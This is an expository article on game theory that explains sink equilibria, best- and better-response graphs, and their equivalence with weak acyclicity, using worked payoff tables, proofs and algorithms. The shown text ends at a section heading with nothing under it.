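# Sink equilibria in games and their correspondence with weak acyclicity

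## Games, best responses and moves between profiles

Game theory uses mathematics to study situations in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. Its best-known idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. The definition doesn't explain how players would reach such a combination, and in many games players who keep improving their own results never do. A sink equilibrium is a broader concept. It is a smallest set of outcomes that players cannot leave when they move one at a time and each mover makes the choice that is best for them at that moment. The set may contain one outcome, or several among which play cycles forever. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every starting point, some sequence of these moves leads to a Nash equilibrium. This holds exactly when each of the game's sink equilibria is a single outcome.

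### Profiles and payoffs

A finite game consists of players 1 to *n* and, for each player *i*, a finite set Sᵢ of strategies and a payoff function uᵢ. A strategy profile s = (s₁, …, sₙ) names one strategy for every player, and uᵢ(s) is the payoff player *i* receives there. Game theorists often write s as (sᵢ, s₋ᵢ), where s₋ᵢ lists the other players' strategies, because much of the theory concerns what *i* would do while the others' strategies stay fixed. The number of profiles is the product of the sizes of the strategy sets, so two players with three strategies each have nine profiles, and twenty players with two strategies each have more than a million.

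A two-player game can be written as a table. One player (Row) chooses a row, and the other (Column) chooses a column. Each cell is a profile and lists both players' payoffs, Row's first. In the game below, both players have the strategies H, T and X.

| | H | T | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **T** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **X** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

These payoffs come from *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011), which adapted the example from *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009). The 2009 version has different labels and smaller payoffs (1 instead of 2, 0.1 instead of 1, and 1, 1 in the corner), but each player ranks the options in the same order, so the same moves are profitable in both.

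The four cells in the top left corner are Matching Pennies. Each player shows heads (H) or tails (T); Row gets 2 if the coins match and Column gets 2 if they differ. The third strategy, X, pays both players 3 if both choose it. Otherwise, a player who chooses X gets 0, except that Row gets 1 by playing X against T. Much of the analysis depends on that payoff of 1.

### Better responses, best responses and equilibria

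At a profile (sᵢ, s₋ᵢ), a strategy s′ᵢ is a better response for player *i* if switching to it gives *i* a strictly higher payoff while the others keep their strategies, so uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ). It is a best response if no strategy in Sᵢ gives *i* a higher payoff against s₋ᵢ. At HT (Row plays H, Column plays T), Row receives 0. Row would receive 2 by switching to T and 1 by switching to X, so both are better responses, but only T is a best response.

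Two profiles form a tie if they differ in one player's strategy and give that player the same payoff. A game without ties is called strict. The H, T, X game has several ties. For example, Row gets 0 from both T and X against H. None of these ties is for the highest payoff, so each player always has exactly one best response. In games where two strategies do tie for the highest payoff, the definition of a best-response move must specify whether a player may switch between them. Fabrikant and colleagues count a change of strategy as a best-response move only if it ends in a best response and raises the mover's payoff, so an indifferent player does not move.

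A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile at which every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. The equilibrium is strict if any player who changes strategy alone ends up worse off. XX is strict because a player who changes strategy alone drops from a payoff of 3 to 0. It is also the only pure equilibrium in the table, because in each of the other eight cells at least one player can gain by changing strategy alone.

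So far every player has picked one strategy with certainty, called a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their expected payoff by changing their own distribution. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may mix. Matching Pennies has no pure equilibrium, and in its only mixed equilibrium both players toss a fair coin. These coin tosses are still an equilibrium after X is added to the game. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin between H and T, Row expects 1 from H, 1 from T and ½ from X, while Column expects 1, 1 and 0 from the same three strategies, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

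Such an equilibrium is odd as a forecast because Row gets the same payoff from H as from T, and so has no reason of their own to play them with equal probability. The even odds matter only because they keep Column indifferent. Randomising is easier to accept for a goalkeeper facing penalties than for a firm choosing where to build a warehouse, and doubts about it are part of why people looked for another solution concept.

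### Playing it out by hand

Best-response dynamics is one of the simplest models of how players might find an equilibrium. As the 2020 paper *When "Better" is better than "Best"* describes it, play starts at some profile, a randomly chosen player switches to the strategy with the highest payoff against the others' current choices, and this step repeats until no player can improve.

If play in the H, T, X game starts at HH, Row gets 2 and has no reason to switch. Column gets 0 and can get 2 by switching to T, which moves play to HT. Row now gets 0, and Row's best response is T, which moves play to TT. There Column gets 0 and switches to H for 2. At TH, Row gets 0, and Row's best response is H, which returns play to HH. The same four moves then repeat.

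No order of turns takes play off the loop. At each of these four profiles, exactly one player wants to move, and that player has exactly one best response, so play either stays where it is or takes the next step round the loop. It therefore never reaches XX, a strict equilibrium that gives both players a higher payoff than any profile on the loop. Even when a game has a unique pure equilibrium that is very good for both players, best-response play may never reach it.

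From other starting points, the outcome depends on which player happens to move first. At HX, both players get 0 and both want to move. If Row moves first, Row's best response to X is X, and play stops at XX. If Column moves first, Column's best response to H is T, and play enters the loop at HT.

If players may take any better response, play can leave the loop. At HT, Row can switch to X for a payoff of 1 instead of to T for a payoff of 2. Column, who then gets 0, does best to switch to X as well, and both players receive 3. This is the only way out of the loop, and it requires Row to take the smaller of two gains. If Row takes the larger gain, it lasts only until Column's next move.

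Where play can end therefore depends on which moves the players may make, and sometimes on where they start and who moves first. A game with nine cells is small enough to check by inspection, but graph terminology helps with larger games.

### Directed graphs

A directed graph is a set of points, called vertices, with arrows, called arcs, running from some of them to others. For a game, the vertices are the profiles and the arcs are the moves that the players may make. The arcs depend only on the direction of each player's preference, not on the size of the gain, so the two versions of the H, T, X game have the same graph. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, argue that a graph of this kind nonetheless underlies many of the central notions of game theory, including strict equilibria and weakly acyclic games.

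A path is a sequence of vertices with an arc from each one to the next. A cycle is a path that returns to its first vertex. For example, HH, HT, TT, TH, HH is a cycle of best-response moves. A vertex v is reachable from a vertex u if there is a path from u to v, and by convention each vertex is reachable from itself.

A strongly connected component is a set of vertices in which each is reachable from every other, and to which no more vertices can be added without losing this property. Every vertex therefore belongs to exactly one component. Under best-response moves, the four profiles of the loop form one component, because following the loop leads from any of them to any other. XX is a component by itself because no arc leaves it. HX is also a component by itself, because two arcs leave it and none leads in, so play that leaves HX never returns. The components with no arc leading out are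 the sink equilibria, and they are the ones that matter for long-run play.

### Random walks

The graph shows where play can go but not how often it visits each profile, which depends on the probabilities of the moves. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005), who introduced sink equilibria in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, pick a player uniformly at random at each step and have that player make a best response. If the player is already playing one, the profile stays the same. The result is a random walk on the graph. This is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state, not on earlier ones.

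Write P(s, t) for the probability that a walk at profile s is at profile t one step later. A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities π, one for each profile and adding up to 1, which one more step of the walk leaves unchanged:

π(t) = Σₛ π(s) P(s, t) for every profile t.

At each of the four profiles in the loop of the H, T, X game, one player is already playing a best response. Half the time that player is selected and the walk stays where it is; otherwise it moves to the next profile. The equation for HT is therefore π(HT) = ½ π(HT) + ½ π(HH), which gives π(HT) = π(HH). The same reasoning applies to the other profiles in the loop, so each of the four has probability ¼. In the long run, a walk that has entered the loop also spends a quarter of its steps at each profile.

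A single component with no way out always has a unique stationary distribution, but a whole game can have several. The H, T, X game has one entirely on XX and another spread evenly over the loop, and any weighted average of the two is also stationary. Which of them describes actual play depends on where the walk ends up. Starting from HX, the walk is equally likely to end at XX or on the loop, depending on which player is randomly picked first.

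### Where the two ideas came from

Weak acyclicity is the older idea and comes from economics. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) wanted to explain how a population settles on a shared way of doing things without anyone imposing it. In the model, players are drawn at random from a large population each time the game is played, and each chooses a best reply to a sample of what earlier players did. Young confined the analysis to weakly acyclic games, in which some sequence of best replies leads from every profile to an equilibrium. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, a short exposition of the model, explains why. A convention takes hold once the players have repeated one strict equilibrium for as long as any of them can remember, but a strict equilibrium can exist while best replies cycle among other profiles, as they do on the H and T profiles.

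The definition has changed slightly since then. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, points out that Young's sequences may include moves between equally good replies, so only strict equilibria count as endpoints. Most later definitions require each move to improve the mover's payoff, and many allow any better response. In a strict game no two replies are equally good, but definitions can still differ on whether moves must be best responses.

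Sink equilibria came from computer science twelve years later, with a different motivation. Goemans and colleagues wanted to know how much selfish behaviour harms a group. The usual measure, the price of anarchy, compares the best result for society with the result in a Nash equilibrium. They objected that many games have no pure equilibrium, and that in many of those, such as auctions, it is unrealistic to assume that players randomise. They also argued that even where pure equilibria exist, repeated selfish moves often fail to reach them, so an equilibrium is a doubtful prediction of what will happen. They therefore started from the moves themselves and studied the set of profiles that the random walk ends up in, a set that exists in every finite game.

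Fabrikant and colleagues state that a game is weakly acyclic if and only if all its sinks are "singletons", that is, pure Nash equilibria. They were probably not the first to see this, since *On incremental deployability* (2018) credits an equivalent statement to a 2008 paper by Fabrikant and Christos Papadimitriou. In that version, the pure equilibria of a weakly acyclic game are exactly the recurrent states of a Markov chain, the states to which a random walk is certain to return.

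## Building the graph of moves and finding its sinks

A fixed procedure finds every sink equilibrium of a game whose payoff table is small enough to write out.

### Definition and procedure

A sink equilibrium is a nonempty set Q of strategy profiles that meets two conditions:

1. For any two profiles s and t in Q, there is a path from s to t.
2. No arc leads from a profile in Q to a profile outside Q.

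Both conditions depend on the arcs, so a game can have different sinks under different rules about which moves count as arcs. By default, this section uses the best-response graph, in which an arc is a move by one player that ends in a best response and raises that player's payoff.

*What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) also describes sinks as minimal closed sets. A set of profiles is closed if no arc leaves it, and a nonempty closed set is minimal if it contains no smaller nonempty closed set. To see that these are the same sets, take a minimal closed set Q and any profile s in it. The profiles reachable from s form a closed set, which lies in Q because no path leaves Q. Since Q is minimal, this set is all of Q. This holds for every s in Q, so each profile in Q can reach every other. Conversely, suppose Q meets the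 two conditions for a sink. Any nonempty closed set inside Q contains everything reachable from its members, which is all of Q, so Q is minimal.

Goemans and colleagues define sinks by contracting the graph, which gives a procedure:

1. List all the strategy profiles.
2. For each profile and each player, look up the player's best responses to the others. If they pay more than the player's current strategy, draw an arc to each resulting profile.
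3. Group the profiles into strongly connected components.
4. Contract each component to a single point. Draw an arc from one point to another if any arc ran between the two components.
5. Keep the points with no arc out. The components they stand for are the sink equilibria.

For the H, T, X game, the second step gives twelve arcs. Each entry in the table below is the profile that results if the player in that column moves.

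| Profile | Row moves to | Column moves to |
|---|---|---|
| HH | – | HT |
| HT | TT | – |
| HX | XX | HT |
| TH | HH | – |
| TT | – | TH |
| TX | XX | TH |
| XH | HH | XX |
| XT | TT | XX |
| XX | – | – |

When finding components by hand, it helps to look first for profiles that no move leads to. Each is a component by itself, because play cannot return to it. Here they are HX, TX, XH and XT. The other two components are XX and the loop, so contracting each component to a point leaves six points. Each of the first four has one arc to the loop and one to XX. The loop and XX have no arcs out, so they are the game's two sink equilibria under best response, with four profiles and one profile respectively.

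### Why play always ends in a sink

Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium because the contracted graph has no cycles. If a cycle passed through two components C and D, every profile in C could reach every profile in D and vice versa, so C and D would be one component. A route that starts at any component and keeps following arcs to other components therefore never visits the same one twice. Since there are finitely many components, the route must end, and it can end only at a component with no outgoing arc, which is a sink. This proof requires only that the game is finite, whereas Nash's theorem on mixed equilibria relies on a fixed-point theorem.

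The route could have started at any profile, so every profile has a path to some sink. Once play enters a sink, it cannot leave, because no arc leads out. It also cannot reach a second sink, because components do not overlap.

A path to a sink doesn't guarantee that play will follow it, but a random walk eventually enters a sink with probability 1. Let N be the number of profiles and p the smallest transition probability on any arc. The shortest path from a profile to a sink visits no profile twice, so it has at most N − 1 arcs, and the walk follows it with probability at least ε = p^(N−1). Wherever the walk starts, the probability that it is still outside every sink after N − 1 steps is therefore at most 1 − ε. The same bound applies to each later round of N − 1 steps, so the probability that the walk is still outside after k rounds is at most (1 − ε)^k, which approaches zero as k grows.

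The bound shows that the walk eventually enters a sink, but it gives a poor estimate of how soon. In the H, T, X game with random best responses, p is ½ and ε is only 1/256, yet the walk enters a sink on its first step from any of the four profiles outside the sinks. In larger games the walk can take very long to reach a sink, and Goemans and colleagues describe a class in which some profiles may be exponentially many moves from any sink.

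The proof requires only that each arc has a positive probability, and researchers have chosen those probabilities in different ways. Goemans and colleagues may pick a player who has no profitable move, whereas Abbadi and colleagues pick only from players who have one. In *Swim till You Sink* (2024), Hakim, Milionis and colleagues make the probability of a profitable move proportional to the mover's gain. On the same set of arcs, all three walks have the same sinks, and every stationary distribution puts all its probability on profiles in those sinks. The walks can differ in how likely they are to end in each sink and how much time they spend at each profile in it.

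### Which moves count as arcs

Milchtaich distinguishes three graphs on the same profiles:

- The improvement graph has an arc for every one-player change of strategy that raises the mover's payoff. This is the better-response graph.
- The best-improvement graph keeps only those arcs that end in a best reply. This is the default best-response graph.
- The best-reply graph has an arc for every change of strategy that ends in a best reply, even if the mover was already playing an equally good one.

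The best-improvement graph consists of the arcs that the other two have in common. It differs from the best-reply graph only when two of a player's strategies tie for the highest payoff. A two-by-two game from Basu and Weibull (1991), in *Strategy subsets closed under rational behavior*, shows how much such ties can matter:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

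If players move only when they gain, the graph has two arcs. From Bottom–Right, Row moves to Top, and from Top–Right, Column moves to Left. Top–Left and Bottom–Left are both pure Nash equilibria, and each is a sink by itself. The improvement and best-improvement graphs are the same here because each player has only one alternative strategy.

In the best-reply graph, indifferent players may also move. At Top–Left, Row can switch to Bottom at no cost, and Column can then switch to Right at no cost. Row now gains by returning to Top, and Column gains by returning to Left. All four profiles therefore form a single sink. Neither equilibrium is strict, and Milchtaich notes that a profile has no arc out of it in the best-reply graph exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. In the other two graphs, the profiles with no arc out are the pure equilibria, strict or not. (This difference also affects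 the test for weak acyclicity.)

Goemans and colleagues used best responses in 2005, but their general definition allows any set of arcs, and an arc can stand for any transition between profiles that has positive probability. They called the sinks of the best-response graph "myopic" sink equilibria, dropping the adjective where the context was clear. They conceded that assuming myopic play is often unrealistic, and suggested that later work consider simultaneous moves and players who plan ahead. They started with single best-response moves partly because the alternatives raise difficult modelling questions, such as what probability to give to two players moving at once.

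Their treatment of ties is less clear. They let a player with several best responses choose among them arbitrarily, which suggests the best-reply graph. But they also describe a pure equilibrium as a profile where each player's best-response move leads back to the same profile, and this is true only if indifferent players keep their current strategies.

Many later papers use the name "sink equilibria" for the sinks of a different graph. Hakim and colleagues define them on the graph of better-or-equal responses, where each tie becomes two arcs, one in each direction. They include ties because a theorem connecting sinks to a model of learning fails without them. Abbadi and colleagues also use this graph, as do Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, who mention that the 2005 concept used best responses. Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The graph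 structure of two-player games*, call the sinks of the same graph "sink components", which avoids the ambiguity. In Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, "sink" alone means a single vertex with no arc out, so the four-profile loop would not count as one.

Ties aside, the choice between best and better responses can also change the sinks, as it does in the H, T, X game. The better-response graph has the same twelve arcs as the best-response graph, plus Row's move from HT to XT. Since XT already had an arc to TT, it now belongs to the same component as the loop. This component has five profiles and is not a sink, because Column can move from XT to XX. XX is the only sink. If ties also count as arcs in both directions, the eight other profiles merge into one component, and XX is still the only sink.

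Suppose that at each step Row or Column is selected with equal probability, and the selected player moves to one of their better responses, each equally likely, or stays put if there are none. Starting from HH, play then takes 30 steps on average to reach XX.

Every best-response arc is also a better-response arc, so a set that is closed under better responses is also closed under best responses. Each better-response sink therefore contains at least one best-response sink, and a game has at least as many best-response sinks as better-response sinks. A best-response sink can also lie outside every better-response sink, as the loop in the H, T, X game does.

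### Shapley's game

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a three-by-three game to show that a natural learning process does not always lead to a Nash equilibrium. In that process, called fictitious play, each player chooses a best response to the other's past play. As Biggar and Papadimitriou point out, Shapley defined the game by inequalities between payoffs and not by particular numbers, so what Shapley described was in effect a graph. With the payoffs 0, 1 and 2 that Abbadi and colleagues use, one way to write the game is:

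| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **B** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **C** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both players choose the same letter, both get 0. Otherwise one gets 2 and the other gets 1. The player with 2 cannot do better. The player with 1 has two alternatives, one of which pays 2 while the other matches the opponent's letter and pays 0. Exactly one arc therefore leaves each of the six profiles off the diagonal, and together these arcs form a cycle:

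AB → AC → BC → BA → CA → CB → AB.

At AA, BB and CC, both players want to move, and every move leads into the cycle. No arc leads back to the diagonal, so each of these three profiles is a component by itself, and the cycle is the game's only sink. The better-response graph has 18 arcs and the best-response graph has 12. The six arcs missing from the best-response graph all start on the diagonal, so both graphs have the same sink. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe this as the smallest two-player graph of its kind whose sink is a cycle of more than four profiles.

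The game also has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each letter with probability ⅓. They match a third of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 1. Once a random walk of best responses enters the sink, it never visits the diagonal. In the long run it spends a sixth of its steps at each of the other six profiles, and each player's average payoff is 1½.

### Sinks and curb sets

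Economists already had a set-valued solution concept before 2005. Basu and Weibull define sets of profiles that are "closed under rational behavior", or curb. Such a set consists of every combination of strategies from nonempty subsets Xᵢ, one for each player *i*. A belief assigns each opponent a probability distribution over the strategies in that opponent's subset. The set is curb if, for every player *i*, Xᵢ contains all of *i*'s best replies to every such belief.

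The whole game is always a curb set, so the interesting ones are the minimal curb sets, which contain no smaller curb set. Basu and Weibull proved that every finite game has at least one minimal curb set, as do many games with infinitely many strategies. A single profile is a curb set exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. For every curb set, at least one mixed Nash equilibrium uses only strategies in that set.

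A curb set is closed under best-response moves, because certainty about what the others will do is one possible belief. It therefore contains at least one best-response sink. In Shapley's game this sink must be the six-profile cycle, in which both players use all three letters. The only product set that contains the cycle is the full table of nine profiles, so the only curb set is the whole game. It includes the three diagonal profiles even though no best response leads to them, while the sink can leave them out because it doesn't have to be a product set.

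Minimal curb sets sometimes coincide with best-response sinks. In the H, T, X game, the two minimal curb sets are exactly its best-response sinks. One contains only XX, and the other contains the four profiles in which both players choose H or T. If Column plays only H and T, X is never Row's best reply, because T gives Row twice the payoff of X whenever Column might play T, and H is better than X if Column is certain to play H.

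Even when a sink is a product set, however, it may not be a curb set. Another of Basu and Weibull's examples has this property:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Middle** | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 2 | 0, 3 |

Row's best reply to Left is Bottom, and Row's best reply to Right is Middle. Column replies to Middle with Left and to Bottom with Right. Best responses therefore cycle through the four profiles in the lower two rows, which form the game's only best-response sink. However, if Row expects Column to play Left with probability 0.3, Top has an expected payoff of 1.9, compared with 1.8 for Bottom and 1.7 for Middle. Top is therefore a best reply to a belief about play inside the sink, and Basu and Weibull find that the only curb set is again the whole game. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top with probability ⅔, so the sink omits the strategy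 that Row uses most often in equilibrium.

The better concept to use here depends on what the players respond to. Row will never return to Top after leaving it if the players react only to each other's latest choices, but may well choose it if they form beliefs from a longer record of play. Allowing better responses enlarges the sink in this game to all six profiles, because Row may then switch from Middle to Top when Column plays Left. In the H, T, X game, allowing them instead lets play leave the loop.

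Walunj, Singhal and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Cycle*, propose a concept that shares features with both. An equilibrium cycle is a product set, as a curb set is, but its definition considers only pure strategies. It has three requirements:

- Whatever the opponents play within the set, each player has a strategy in the set that pays more than any strategy outside it.
- At every profile in the set, at least one player can gain by moving to another strategy in the set, and that strategy also pays more than any outside it.
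- No smaller closed product set meets the first two requirements.

In Basu and Weibull's three-by-two game, the four-profile sink meets all three. Walunj and colleagues designed the concept mainly for games in which best responses may not exist. In one of their examples, two firms each place a banner along a road of length 1. Each firm gains the attention of drivers from its own banner to the next one, or to the end of the road. The ideal position is just past the rival's banner, but there is no closest position past it, so a firm can always do slightly better by moving nearer. The firms leapfrog each other until one passes the midpoint, and the other then does best to return to the start. The equilibrium cycle is the set of positions in which both firms are in the first half of the road. A list of profiles and arcs cannot represent this game because the firms have infinitely many possible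 positions.

### How long the computation takes

For a finite game, the main computational difficulty is the size of the graph. Standard algorithms based on depth-first search find all the strongly connected components in time proportional to the number of vertices plus arcs. But the better-response graph can have far more arcs than the table has payoffs. If each of *n* players has *k* strategies, the table contains *nk*ⁿ payoffs. Without ties, the graph has one arc between any two profiles that differ in exactly one player's strategy, for a total of *nk*ⁿ(*k* − 1)/2 arcs. With two players and 1,000 strategies each, the table has two million payoffs and the graph has almost a billion arcs.

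Hakim and colleagues avoid drawing most of these arcs. They prove that the sinks of the better-or-equal response graph can be found in time near-linear in the size of the payoff table. The proof replaces the full graph with a smaller one in which exactly the same profiles can reach each other. It treats each line of the table separately, where a line consists of the profiles that one player can choose between while the others stay put. For each line, the method is:

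1. Sort the profiles by the moving player's payoff, from lowest to highest.
2. Draw an arc from each profile to the next one in the order.
3. Where several profiles tie, add an arc from the last of them back to the first, so that each can reach the others.

In the H, T, X game, when Column plays T, Row's payoffs rise from 0 at HT to 1 at XT and 2 at TT. The smaller graph keeps the arcs from HT to XT and from XT to TT but drops the direct arc from HT to TT, which the other two make unnecessary. When Column plays H, Row gets 0 at both TH and XH and 2 at HH. The method links TH and XH in both directions and adds an arc from XH to HH. The direct arc from TH to HH is dropped, but HH can still be reached from TH through XH.

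The same reasoning works for every line. A move to a higher payoff becomes a series of smaller steps up the order, so every profile that was reachable still is. Each step is itself a better-or-equal response, so no other profiles become reachable. The components and sinks are therefore unchanged. On average, each line adds at most 1½ arcs per profile, and without ties it adds less than one. In the example with 1,000 strategies per player, the number of arcs falls from 999 million to just under two million. Sorting is the only step that takes more than linear time, and it multiplies the work by about log *k*.

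The smaller graph preserves reachability, so it is suitable for finding the sinks. But it drops the arc between HT and TT, which is Row's best response, so a random walk on it would behave differently from one on the original graph. Calculating how often play visits each profile therefore requires the original arcs.

The best-response graph usually needs no such reduction. If every player always has a single best response, at most one arc per player leaves each profile, so there are never more arcs than payoffs. The procedure then only has to find the highest payoff in each line, without sorting, so it takes linear time. When strategies tie for the highest payoff, the number of arcs can grow again, because each worse strategy has an arc to every tied one. Adding a vertex for each line solves this, with arcs from the worse profiles to the new vertex and from the new vertex to each of the best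 profiles.

These running times are measured in terms of the size of the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. With forty players and two strategies each, the table holds about 44 trillion payoffs. Games this large therefore need a compressed description, and finding their sinks can be much harder.

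## Testing weak acyclicity through the sinks

The sizes of a game's sinks determine whether the game is weakly acyclic, but only if the definition of weak acyclicity and the graph use the same moves.

A game is weakly acyclic under better response if, from every strategy profile, some path of better-response moves leads to a pure Nash equilibrium. Weak acyclicity under best response is defined the same way, but with best-response moves. The path may have no moves, so a profile that is already an equilibrium meets either condition. Fabrikant and colleagues, like Marden and colleagues, use "weakly acyclic" without a qualifier to mean the better-response version. Some economists call the two versions the weak finite-improvement path property and the weak finite best-response path property.

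Weak acyclicity requires only that every strategy profile has a path to an equilibrium, and the players may not follow that path. Acyclicity is a much stronger property because it rules out cycles in the graph, so every sequence of moves ends at an equilibrium.

### The equivalence and its proof

A finite game is weakly acyclic if and only if each of its sink equilibria is a single profile. This holds when weak acyclicity and the sinks are both defined by the better-response graph, and also when both are defined by the best-response graph.

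Suppose the game is weakly acyclic, and let Q be any sink. From any profile in Q, some path leads to a pure equilibrium e. No arc leaves Q, so e is also in Q. No player can gain by moving at e, so no arc leaves e. But every profile in a sink can reach every other, so Q contains only e.

Conversely, suppose that every sink is a single profile. Every profile has a path to some sink, so a path leads from any profile s to a profile e with no outgoing arc. If a player could gain by deviating at e, that player would have a best response with a higher payoff than the current strategy, and both graphs would have an arc for it. So no player can gain, and e is a pure equilibrium.

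Equivalently, a game is weakly acyclic exactly when it has as many sinks as pure equilibria. It cannot have fewer, because each pure equilibrium is a sink by itself. The H, T, X game has one pure equilibrium. It has one sink under better response and two under best response, so it is weakly acyclic only under better response. Shapley's game has one sink and no pure equilibrium, so it is not weakly acyclic under either.

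In *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink Equilibria*, Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009) study the problem of deciding whether a game has a "non-singleton" sink equilibrium, meaning one with more than one profile. A game has such a sink exactly when it is not weakly acyclic.

### Searching backwards from the equilibria

The test doesn't require a full list of the sinks. It is usually easier to start from the pure equilibria and follow the arcs backwards:

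1. Mark every pure equilibrium. If there are none, the game is not weakly acyclic.
2. Mark every profile that has an arc to a marked profile.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The game is weakly acyclic if and only if every profile ends up with a mark.

In a two-player table, this is easy to do by eye. For better responses, you start from a marked cell and mark every cell in its column where Row gets less and every cell in its row where Column gets less. For best responses, you do the same, but search a line only if the marked cell gives the player who moves along it the highest payoff on that line.

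In the H, T, X game the search starts at XX. The first round marks HX and TX, where Row gets less than at XX, and XH and XT, where Column does. The second round marks HT, because Row can move from there to XT and raise its payoff from 0 to 1. The next three rounds mark HH, TH and TT in turn, so every profile is marked. Under best response the first round is the same, but the search then stops because X is not Row's best response to T. The graph therefore has no arc from HT to XT, and the four profiles of the loop remain unmarked.

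If the search stops before marking every profile, the obstacle to weak acyclicity is among the unmarked profiles. None of them has an arc to a marked profile, since it would then be marked itself. They therefore form a closed set, which must contain at least one sink. The set contains no pure equilibrium, so every sink in it has more than one profile.

A mark means that play can reach an equilibrium, but not that it must. A second backward search, starting from the unmarked profiles, finds the marked profiles from which play can also reach an unmarked one and then never reach an equilibrium. In the H, T, X game under best response, these are HX, TX, XH and XT, where whether play reaches an equilibrium depends on who moves first.

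As before, a program can avoid listing all the better-response arcs of a large table by sorting each line by the mover's payoff. It then only has to track the highest marked payoff on each line, because every profile on that line where the mover gets less is also marked.

Apt and Simon (2012), in *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games*, use a stricter version of the search to study a scheduler, who decides whose turn it is to move but not which better response that player chooses. Their search marks a profile only if some player there can gain by moving and all of that player's better responses lead to marked profiles. They prove that a scheduler can guarantee an equilibrium from every starting point exactly when this search marks the whole table. A scheduler who remembers earlier play can do no better than one who looks only at the current profile.

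The H, T, X game fails this stricter test even though it is weakly acyclic under better response. At HT only Row wants to move, so the scheduler has to select Row, and Row may choose T instead of X.

### Weak potentials

Another way to show that a game is weakly acyclic is to find a weak potential, which assigns a number P(s) to each profile s so that, from every profile that is not a pure equilibrium, at least one allowed move leads to a profile with a higher number. Building on earlier work, Milchtaich gives a short proof that a finite game is weakly acyclic if and only if it has a weak potential. The result applies to both better and best responses.

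A weak potential is sufficient. From any profile, players can keep making moves that raise P for as long as such moves exist. Play never returns to an earlier profile, because P increases with every move. There are finitely many profiles, so the sequence must end, and it can end only at a pure equilibrium.

In the other direction, suppose that the game is weakly acyclic. Let P(s) be minus the smallest number of moves that leads from s to a pure equilibrium. Every equilibrium then has the value 0. From any other profile, the first move along a shortest path reduces the remaining distance by one, so it raises P by one. In the H, T, X game under better response, this gives the following values:

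| | H | T | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| **T** | −4 | −5 | −1 |
| **X** | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The backward search produces these numbers as it runs, because the round in which it marks a profile is that profile's distance from the nearest equilibrium. Anyone can then check the result without repeating the search, by confirming that each profile below 0 has a move to a higher value and that the profiles at 0 are equilibria.

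A weak potential P also directly rules out sinks with more than one profile. Suppose such a sink existed, and consider its profile with the highest value of P. This profile is not an equilibrium, so some move from it raises P. That move must leave the sink, which is impossible.

An ordinary potential has to rise with every allowed move, and by Milchtaich's theorem one exists exactly when the game is acyclic. The numbers above are not an ordinary potential, because only eight of the thirteen better-response arcs in the H, T, X game raise P and the other five lower it. Row's move from HT to TT, for example, lowers P from −2 to −5.

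Milchtaich also characterizes weak acyclicity through priority rules, which forbid some of the moves in the graph but leave at least one at every profile that is not an equilibrium. A game is weakly acyclic exactly when some priority rule leaves a graph without cycles. In the H, T, X game, one such rule forbids the five moves that lower P. Each of the eight profiles other than XX then has one move left, and every path ends at XX. At HT, this rule stops Row from taking the larger of two gains.

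Slides by La and Pal (2015) define weakly acyclic games through a weak potential, described as a global objective aligned with at least one player's payoff at every non-equilibrium profile. The word "objective" can mislead, because the function need not measure anything that the players or a planner would care about. The sum of the players' payoffs, a natural candidate, is not a weak potential for the H, T, X game. The sum is 2 at HT, and neither of Row's two profitable moves raises it: it stays at 2 at TT and falls to 1 at XT. The path to the best outcome for both players therefore passes through a profile with a lower total payoff.

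### A pure equilibrium is not enough

Every weakly acyclic game has a pure equilibrium, but many games with a pure equilibrium are not weakly acyclic. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*, give this example:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
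| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Top–Left is the only pure equilibrium, and it gives each player far more than any other profile. The backward search from it marks the other profiles in the top row and left column, then stops. The four profiles in the lower right corner form a version of Matching Pennies. A player there who switches alone to Top or Left gets 0, so neither player does, and the four profiles are a sink.

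Allowing better responses doesn't help here, unlike in the H, T, X game, because at each profile in the corner exactly one player can gain by moving, and that player has exactly one better response. Yongacoglu and colleagues let several players move at once, which can only add paths, but it adds none here because two players never want to move at the same time.

According to Bokrantz, *The Evolution of Conventions* contains a two-player game with the same problem, in which the cycle consists of twelve best replies.

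### A cycle is not a counterexample

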